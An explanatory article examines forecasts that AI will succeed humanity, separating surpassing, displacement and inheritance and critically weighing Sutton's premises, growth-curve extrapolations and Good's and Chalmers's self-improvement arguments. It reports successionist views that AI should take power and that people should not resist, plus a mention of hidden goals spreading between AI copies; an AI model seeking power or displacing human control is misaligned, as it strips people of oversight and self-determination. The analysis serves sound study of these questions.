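# Whether AI would be humanity's successor, and whether future minds could exceed the sum of human parts

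## What it means to say that AI will succeed humanity

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace humans as the most capable and powerful intelligence on Earth. Some people who forecast this also recommend that humanity accept or even welcome it, a view called successionism. Many others who make the forecast dread it. Forecasters often add that future minds would surpass any individual human, and even all human minds combined.

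The idea that AI will succeed humanity is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, gave it nearly its modern form in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves, so that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Two years later he argued the opposite in the same newspaper, treating machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than as rivals, in an essay reprinted in Project Gutenberg's *Canterbury Pieces*. In 1872 he told Charles Darwin, in the letter *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, that the chapter on machines in his novel *Erewhon* only showed how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd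 proposition. The roboticist Hans Moravec was serious when he described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in 1988. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was also serious when he forecast, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In the 2020s AI researchers took up the idea. The best known of them, Richard Sutton, told a Toronto conference in 2023 that AIs might come to assert their place as our "successors" and that people should not resist their rise, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. By August 2026 leading developers were announcing that the singularity had arrived, according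 to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). They meant that machines had begun to speed up their own development, which is a milder claim than Vinge's because his Singularity required superhuman intelligence.

Most of the systems in the present debate are language models, programs that compute how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. To write, the model picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers start with billions of adjustable numbers and run the program on an enormous body of text, written mostly by humans, called the training data. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the model's errors in predicting the next word. The model picks up grammar and facts through this process, without programmers supplying them. Developers then usually train it further with examples of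 good answers and with rewards for results they can check, such as a correct proof. An AI agent can "perceive, reason, and act", in the wording of The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Many current agents consist of a language model in a loop. Surrounding software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, carries out the action the model selects, and returns the result so the model can select the next action.

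### Surpassing, displacement and inheritance

In ordinary speech a new chief executive succeeds the old one by taking over her office, whether or not he is any better at the job. A daughter succeeds her father in the family firm partly because she is his daughter. The word "successor" carries both of these meanings into the debate about AI, along with a suggestion of improvement, and arguments go wrong when evidence for one meaning slides across to another. Three terms keep them apart:

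- **Surpassing**: AI does better than humans at what humans do, whoever stays in charge.
- **Displacement**: AI takes over the resources and decisions that humans now hold.
- **Inheritance**: AI descends from humanity and carries on something of it, so that it counts as an heir.

Succession in the full sense requires all of them together.

Surpassing humans, displacing them and inheriting from them can happen separately. A chess engine on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but it displaces no one, because people still organise the tournaments, collect the prize money and decide when to switch the engine on. A pathogen that killed everybody would remove humans from every position they hold, though it can do nothing that people do and would carry on nothing of theirs. A small language model that an archive trained on a dead novelist's letters would preserve something of her turn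 of phrase, but it would write worse than she did and control nothing.

Displacement needs the most care, because people can lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A single person or a collective such as a government can have control at one level while lacking it at another. On this definition, AI far below human level can already reduce people's control by disrupting the things they rely on. A city whose automated traffic system fails every morning has lost some control over its streets, but the traffic system has gained none. The pathogen, too, would take control from people without giving it to a machine. Displacement also requires an AI that sets its own goals, or at least decides in place of the people who used to decide.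 Even a mediocre program could fill this role if a ministry handed it benefit decisions because it was cheap.

Displacement is also different from extinction. Butler expected that man would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed and kindly treated, because the machines would still need people to build and repair them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a similar idea among people working on AI in San Francisco. In what they call handover, humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, and entrusts the direction of its future to an AI. Her evidence is a few weeks of conversation and some published essays, so it cannot show how common the view is, but it does show that some insiders consider displacement without extinction a good result. When Sutton spoke in Toronto, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to talk of smarter beings exterminating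 less smart ones, because the historical record holds "virtually zero instances" of it. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt extermination but not displacement, since humans could survive as horses have, with very little say in what happens.

One can also expect AI to surpass humans in many ways without displacing humanity. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted experts' published statements into camps. One camp expects AI to take over some or most of the tasks people now perform without ending human civilisation or overturning its politics. Even the members who foresee nearly complete automation think humans will stay in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. The paper calls this view the "replacement doctrine", an unfortunate name, since in this view AI replaces human labour but not human ownership.

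People who look forward to a non-human future disagree among themselves about inheritance. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, which is hostile to both camps, Torres (2026) distinguishes those who want to replace us with wholly new machines from those who want people to become "posthumans" by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers. Torres compares the new machines to an invasive species let loose on an island, while successionists, in a definition Torres quotes, regard the same machines as "our rightful heir". Both descriptions could fit the same AI, with the same abilities and power, but they differ over whether anything of humanity would survive in it.

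### The sum of human parts

The claim about scale is also ambiguous, because an AI "greater than all human minds put together" could be measured against three baselines. The first is the best single person at each task. The second is the pooled work of many people acting separately. The third is organised civilisation, meaning people together with their firms, universities, libraries and division of labour.

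Writers on the subject switch between comparing AI with one person and comparing it with all of humanity, often without saying so. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparison with a single person, as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Good expected such a machine to set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, but this definition leaves open whose performance counts. Amadori and colleagues record that experts use the word for two very different achievements, surpassing the brightest human minds and surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity.

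Suppose a thousand mathematicians receive the same hundred problems. The best of them solves 40 working alone, and the whole group's separate solutions cover 70. If they instead run seminars, split the problems into parts and build on one another's partial results, they solve 90. A machine that solves 60 outperforms every individual mathematician but solves fewer problems than the group, whether or not its members collaborate.

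The pool can never score below the best individual, since that individual belongs to it. An organised group can, because its members may persuade each other to abandon a right answer. Vinge hoped that computer networks would at last produce human teams "more effective than their component members", which suggests he thought some existing teams were not. But organisation also makes possible things that separate effort cannot. A million people each trying to build a microchip factory alone would end up with no factories. "Sum" is the wrong word for such work, since the separate contributions add up to nothing until somebody coordinates them.

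A single mind could also do as much thinking as a large group of people through speed alone. Vinge called a humanlike mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity." At a million times human speed, it would do as much thinking in a year as a million people. It might still never have a thought that was beyond a person. Vinge doubted that speed was the important thing, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

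Whether AI could exceed civilisation depends on whether civilisation includes its tools. Vinge counted a computer on the human side when he remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If civilisation includes its tools and AI is one of them, no AI can exceed civilisation, because civilisation with the AI is always at least as capable as the AI alone. The comparison therefore makes sense only if AI is excluded from the human side.

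To judge whether a machine could do a particular person's job, it is enough to compare it with a single worker. Whether AI could displace humanity depends on how it compares with organised civilisation, because the world's resources are held by governments, armies and companies rather than by any lone genius. An AI that outperformed every individual human but not human institutions would be in roughly the position of a very gifted employee.

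### Sutton's four premises

Sutton's argument is the most compact recent case for succession. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of September 2025, asked him for his view of succession, and Sutton called it inevitable, on four grounds:

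1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Together, the claims about research (2 and 3) imply that AI will surpass humans, and the claim about power (4) implies that it will then displace them. The lack of consensus (1) matters because a body that could act for everyone might prevent this by halting the research, or by ensuring that humans kept control of resources whatever the machines could do. Vinge had made a similar point about competition. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and feared it, the economic and military advantage of each step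 in automation is so compelling that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Sutton makes a weaker assumption, that humanity has no common will. He would like to keep it that way, though others might try to change it. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at UCLA, he urges people to avoid centralised control based on fear and to seek decentralised cooperation.

Sutton's confidence about research does not rest on language models, which he considers a dead end because they learn to reproduce what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Patel answered that developers already train these models by reward as well, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The succession argument does not depend on who is right, because its premise specifies no method. The premise also specifies no date,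 which makes it easy to believe and very hard to refute. Sutton's alternative, a design for agents that keep learning throughout their working lives, remains largely a plan. The Tech reported that he told an audience at MIT in May 2026 that he could not show large-scale examples because the reliable continual learning the design needs does not yet exist.

The conclusion that succession is inevitable depends on four premises all being true. Sutton thinks all four are "clear and sure to happen", and Patel said he agreed with them all. Slight doubt about each premise makes the conclusion noticeably weaker. If someone gives the first premise a probability of 90 per cent, and each later one 90 per cent assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 41 per cent. Succession might still come about by another route,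 so these figures are lower bounds on its probability, but they fall well short of the certainty that "inevitable" implies.

Sutton's conclusion also covers more than succession by AI alone. He spoke of succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans", meaning people whose abilities AI has extended. Vinge likewise listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, of which only the first leaves people out: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Someone could therefore accept all of Sutton's premises and expect power to pass to altered humans. That would displace everyone who remained unaltered, but AI would not have displaced humanity.

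None of the premises concerns inheritance. Under the second, human researchers build the new intelligence, but something humans build need not carry on anything of theirs. Sutton did bring up kinship a few minutes later in the interview. He said people could call the AIs their offspring and take pride in them, or call them alien and be horrified, and that "it's our choice". If kinship is a choice, it does not follow from the premises. His technical goals also fit poorly with the idea of an heir. He told the MIT audience that he wants to design an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns everything from its own experience, with as little human knowledge built in as possible. A language model, which consists almost entirely of what its developers could extract from human writing, more plausibly inherits something from humanity, but Sutton expects that line of research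 to fail.

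## Arguing from long-run trends

Sutton expects researchers to reach superintelligence eventually, but his premises don't set a date. Forecasters who give a date usually get it by extrapolating a trend. They choose something measurable, such as the computing power that a thousand dollars buys, fit a curve to its past values and extend the curve into the future. They take the year when it crosses a level chosen to represent humanity as the date of succession. *Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly describes such arguments as a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

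A forecaster extrapolating a long-run trend has to decide what counts as a data point, which family of curves to fit, and where to draw the line that represents humanity. A forecaster who treats crossing that line as succession also assumes that whatever crosses it takes power.

### Growth that reaches infinity

One equation covers most of the curves in this debate:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here y is the quantity, t is time in years, and a and b are constants that the forecaster estimates from data. The growth rate, as a proportion of y, is a·y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and y grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as y rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The quantity then becomes infinite after a finite time:

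t* = 1/(a·b·y₀^b)

where y₀ is the starting value. Take y₀ = 1, a = 0.02 a year and b = 0.5. Growth starts at 2 per cent a year and y diverges after 1/(0.02 × 0.5 × 1) = 100 years. The first doubling takes about 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into the century. Exponential growth from the same 2 per cent start gives only a 7.4-fold rise.

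| Years from start | y with b = 0.5 | y with b = 0 (exponential) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 7.2 |
| 100 | infinite | 7.4 |

Halfway through, the two curves are close enough that rough data might not be enough to tell them apart. The date of the divergence is also very sensitive to b. Growth diverges after 200 years if b is 0.25, and after 500 if b is 0.1. If b is below zero, growth slows and never diverges.

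### The price of computation

The best-known trend argument comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a double exponential to the data, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially.

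He estimated a brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He then multiplied that by ten billion brains to get the capacity of the human race. On his curve, $1,000 would buy as much computing capacity as one brain by about 2023 and as much as all human brains by about 2049. This is the most literal version of the sum of human parts, and at best it corresponds to the pooled work of people acting separately.

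The 2049 date depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. Kurzweil's formula puts $1,000 of computing at about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000, roughly 56 doublings short of the human race's capacity. On his curve, the doubling time falls from 14 months to 8, so 56 doublings fit into 49 years. At a steady one doubling a year, they would take until 2056, and at the pace of the 1950s, until 2112. An error in the estimate of the brain's capacity matters much less, as he points out, because a tenfold error adds or removes only three or four doublings.

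He attributes the trend to feedback, since better computers help engineers design better computers. In his equations, though, feedback alone produces ordinary exponential growth. The double exponential appears only when he adds exponentially growing spending on computers, so his dates depend on people continuing to increase that spending.

Kurzweil accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, using scanning robots the size of blood cells, which he expected to be viable by 2030. The language models of the 2020s learned from text instead, so his curve had no bearing on how the software advanced. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, reports his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can, and that by 2045 people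 will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions contain so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

Kurzweil calls the result a singularity. Vinge took the word from mathematics, where it applies when the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity, as CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains. Kurzweil concedes that his curve, a double exponential, has a finite value at every date. He means that progress will look infinitely fast to people who have not merged with their machines.

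The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the growth will stop well short of that. An S-curve, or logistic curve, rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and flattens below a ceiling, as the number of rabbits does in a new habitat. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. By the time growth begins to look explosive, at what he calls the knee, it has covered up to about 13 per cent of the distance to the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he estimates that a roughly tenfold increase remains after the knee, while Kurzweil's forecast requires a ten-billion-fold increase between 2023 and 2049.

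Kurzweil had already answered a version of this objection. He wrote that each technology follows an S-curve, but that engineers switch to a new one when the old one nears its limit. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in his data, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

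Modis's argument also has a weakness, because a pure exponential has no knee. On an ordinary graph, it seems to turn upwards near the right-hand edge wherever one stops drawing. Someone who stopped in 1950 would have seen a knee there, yet by Kurzweil's formula the computing that $1,000 buys grew by a factor of about two billion over the next fifty years. Modis is surely right that there is a ceiling, and Kurzweil agrees, though he doesn't expect it to matter for a couple of centuries. But succession requires only that the ceiling be above humanity's line, and the early part of a curve does not show where the ceiling is.

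Modis and Kurzweil also drew opposite conclusions from the same list of events. Modis had gathered turning points in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, including himself, and called them "Canonical Milestones", according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Most of the dates are Modis's averages of clustered events. Kurzweil presented the milestones as evidence of acceleration, while Modis fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that change had peaked around 1990. Modis returned to the question with twenty more years of data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. If the trend were exponential, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. His S-curve put the next one at about 2033.

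But somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone who ranked the AI advances of the 2010s alongside the earlier entries could say that a milestone had arrived on time. Any such list also leans towards acceleration, because its compilers can name dozens of inventions from the past century and very few from the Stone Age. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) criticised Kurzweil for lacking precise definitions, carefully checked data and estimates of uncertainty. The same criticism applies to the milestones, and Modis recalls that the makers of the BBC programme Horizon found even his publications "too speculative".

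### Economic growth

Measuring growth by world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, avoids having to choose milestones. The economist Robin Hanson was the first to model the very long history of world product as a series of separate eras. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000) used 54 estimates reaching back to two million BC. In the version he preferred, the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. The average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, a type of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case 2004.

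Hanson then estimated how quickly the economy would double in a fourth era if growth sped up by as much as it had in earlier transitions. Industry doubles about 144 times as fast as farming did. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144 gives 2.3 weeks, and the other two ratios he used give 1.3 and 2.1 weeks. He thought such a transition was likely within a century, and mentioned computers replacing most human labour as one possible cause.

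That forecast generalises from three ratios, one of which he took from the growth of animal brains before there was any economy. It also changed considerably between versions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 the estimate was a couple of weeks, and in December Hanson (2000) wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time in days. His alternative model, a simple sum of exponentials, fitted almost as well and allowed doubling times from 18 days to four years. The arrival date was even less certain. Two of the dates his preferred model produced, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, and other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

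The method did pass one test. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. (His preferred model predicted 22-fold.) That is good evidence that an era of growth tends to continue. It doesn't show that the method can predict the start of a new era, and only two such starts are on record for the world economy.

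In a 2020 article for the funder Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted the accelerating equation instead. His series for world product runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people lived at subsistence level, to about $74 trillion in 2019. He estimated b at about 0.55, close to the value in the worked example. Since wars, plagues and inventions have pushed growth off any smooth path, he added random shocks and simulated thousands of possible histories. In the median simulation starting from 2019, world product became infinite in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side.

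Roodman shows where the acceleration could come from. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, so that the same inputs yield twice as much, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next generation, which triples every input and the technology too, and so multiplies output by nine. After two generations, output is 36 times its starting level. The standard growth models of the 1950s avoid this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it.

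He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation must fail somewhere and that the human economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. The model also fits poorly where the data are best. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded more than 90 per cent of simulations based on earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

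In 1960, as Roodman recounts, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, now about five weeks away. The choice of day seems to be a joke, but the fit was serious. The trend had held for centuries, but it failed within a decade of publication. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, largely because richer people had fewer children.

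Another problem is that nobody measured output in 5000 BCE, so the economist Brad DeLong, who assembled Hanson's series, inferred it from population estimates. DeLong (1998) also multiplied output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods, though he published a series without the adjustment too. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the premodern figures and judged most of them "extremely unreliable". An influential 1993 paper by Michael Kremer had found that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to b = 1. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that the data fit a single jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long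 acceleration.

A reply beneath Garfinkel's summary accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. It argues that steady acceleration is still the better bet, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate eras and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data improve. Even if Kremer's exact claim is wrong, growth could still explode, since any b above zero eventually produces an explosion. A single jump in the past also does not rule out another. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* argues, in discussing Hanson, that if industry was a new mode of growth, a faster one may follow.

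More recent growth gives less support to acceleration. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy treats growth as roughly constant since 1900, but finds that economic models typically predict an explosion if AI can do most human work, because machines could then produce more machines without waiting for a new generation of workers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this result depends on the precise value of one parameter, which sets how much extra output each addition of capital yields. If it is slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth settles down, but if it is slightly above 1, output grows to infinity. Ancient history cannot supply that value for an economy run by AI, so using the economic trend to predict what AI will do requires assuming a good deal about AI first.

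### Stages of the universe

Sutton's trend is the longest and has no measurements. He told Patel that AI begins one of "the four great stages of the universe". Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. In his account, the makers of designed minds would understand them and could change them at will, and those minds could design others. In a lecture in Singapore, he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe", though he thought superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

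Sutton's four stages give only three transitions, and he chose the stages after the fact, with the newest at the end. Kurzweil instead lists cells, DNA, a toolmaking species and technology, and expects the next stage to be a hybrid of biological and machine thinking, which would still include people. The history of the cosmos gives no reason to prefer one list over the other. The earlier steps also don't make the later ones look inevitable, since planets are common but scientists have so far confirmed life on only one.

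Even if the stages were real, they would be a poor model for displacement, because each one added something and left most of the earlier material in place. Dust still exists alongside stars and planets, and bacteria still flourish alongside everything that evolved after them. Sutton's best point is the difference between copying a mind and designing one, but language models don't fit that well either. By his own standard they are only half designed, since their developers design only the training and nobody fully understands what comes out of it.

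### Trends in AI itself

Records of AI progress are short, but they were made at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026.

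The estimated speed of this trend depends on the starting date. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates fall between these extremes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months for METR's trend.

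The measure has also reached its upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current task set contains too few long tasks. In June it published figures for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but described them as not robust. So we can't tell from this series whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026.

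If the trend still continues from 16 hours, and the threshold for humanity is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. These would take 1.7 years at 89 days each, or 3.7 years at 196 days each. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach the threshold in late 2027 or late 2029, depending only on which stretch of the same record one extends. The choice of threshold matters as much. A working life of 40 such years is 80,000 hours, more than twelve doublings away, which would take about three years at the faster pace and six and a half at the slower. Both thresholds measure one person's work. The scale has no obvious way to place a task that needs ten thousand people in different trades for a decade, so even a very long horizon would not show how AI compares with organised civilisation.

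The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of long tasks by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It also reports that the pace nearly doubled after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship 167. Scores rose by about 16 points a year between those two models, so progress has been fast and steady since 2024, without clear signs of further acceleration.

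On this index, AI has advanced in roughly a straight line since 2024, while METR's horizon grew exponentially over much of the same period. These trends are compatible, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Whether progress looks like an "explosion" can therefore depend on the choice of scale. The index also has no score that marks human ability. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 places it above older models, but nobody has said what score would match the abilities of a civilisation.

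### Tasks, power and inheritance

If one of these curves did cross a sensible line for human ability, AI would have surpassed people at something, but not necessarily displaced them. Kurzweil did not infer displacement from his own curve. He thought superhuman machines would appear to biological humanity as "transcendent servants", using a trivial share of their powers to meet its wishes.

Hanson's model comes closest of these to measuring displacement. One parameter sets how far a new way of producing things replaces the old one. Hanson estimated it at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, well above the neutral value of 1, and attributed the high value to farmers and hunters competing for land and labour. His estimate for the arrival of industry was 0.094, because industry and farming helped each other grow. An economy built on AI could double every two weeks with either value. He used industry's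 value to plot the next transition, but he had no data on whether AI would work alongside people, as factories did with farms, or crowd them out, as farmers did hunters. The parameter also covers only methods of production, not who would own the machines.

None of these measures reflects inheritance. A dollar of output adds the same amount to world product whether or not the machine that produced it was trained on human writing.

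## Whether minds can go far beyond the human level

Extending a curve past the human level presupposes that minds can exceed that level, as do Sutton's two premises about research. The main reason to think they can is that many of the brain's limits come from the body, and machines don't have those limits.

### The limits of the brain

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a body can spare. Its signals are also slow by engineering standards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with an ordinary processor, which runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while computers can send theirs as light. Much of what a person knows is lost when they die, but developers can copy a trained AI model with everything it has learned. El Louadi and Ben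 Romdhane think this advantage could produce a collective intelligence well beyond isolated brains (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025).

None of this proves that a larger or faster mind would be better, but anyone who thinks the human level is the limit has to explain why the limit lies exactly there. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* (2010) that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence.

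Processors cycle faster than neurons fire, but tens of billions of neurons work at the same time, so a faster cycle does not translate directly into faster thought. A fast mind would also have to wait for physical processes. A biologist who thought a million times faster than her colleagues would wait just as long as they do for a mouse to grow old.

Sutton told Patel that an AI with spare computing power would have to choose between making itself more capable and sending out a copy to study something else and report back. He warned that absorbing the copy's knowledge could be dangerous, because it might contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the original.

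Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, which is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. He thinks any of them could eventually build the other two.

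Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence has to outperform organised civilisation, because civilisation is one of the existing systems it is compared with. He had earlier been unwilling to count any group as a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he excluded the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

### Machines that design machines

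A machine slightly better than people might go on to become much better. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Irving John Good proposed a mechanism, arguing that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Nobody did, but that does not refute the mechanism.

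Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also depends on the absence of "defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

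Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI can be built. First, the brain is a machine, so a sufficiently close simulation of it should behave as it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent could reply that evolution took too much time or luck to repeat.

Going beyond the best human mind depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction creates human-level minds, but people can't produce more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Learning algorithms are extendible, since developers improve them all the time.

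Chalmers's argument assumes less than Sutton's. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and even language models are only partly designed. Machines could therefore surpass people even if Sutton is wrong that researchers will work out how intelligence works.

The argument depends most on the step to superintelligence. That step requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He wrote that perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument is to claim that this thesis fails. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

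### When the feedback dies out

Suppose a machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, and each later generation's gain is r times the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − r), however many generations follow.

| r | Gain after 5 generations | Gain after 20 generations | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
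| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | no limit |

Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, has an r of 0.5. At an r of exactly 1, ability has no limit but does not explode, because it rises by the same 10 points each time. Just above 1, the gains grow only slowly. A savings account that pays 1 per cent has an r of 1.01, since each year's interest is 1.01 times the last, and CITP observes that nobody with such an account experiences a "wealth explosion".

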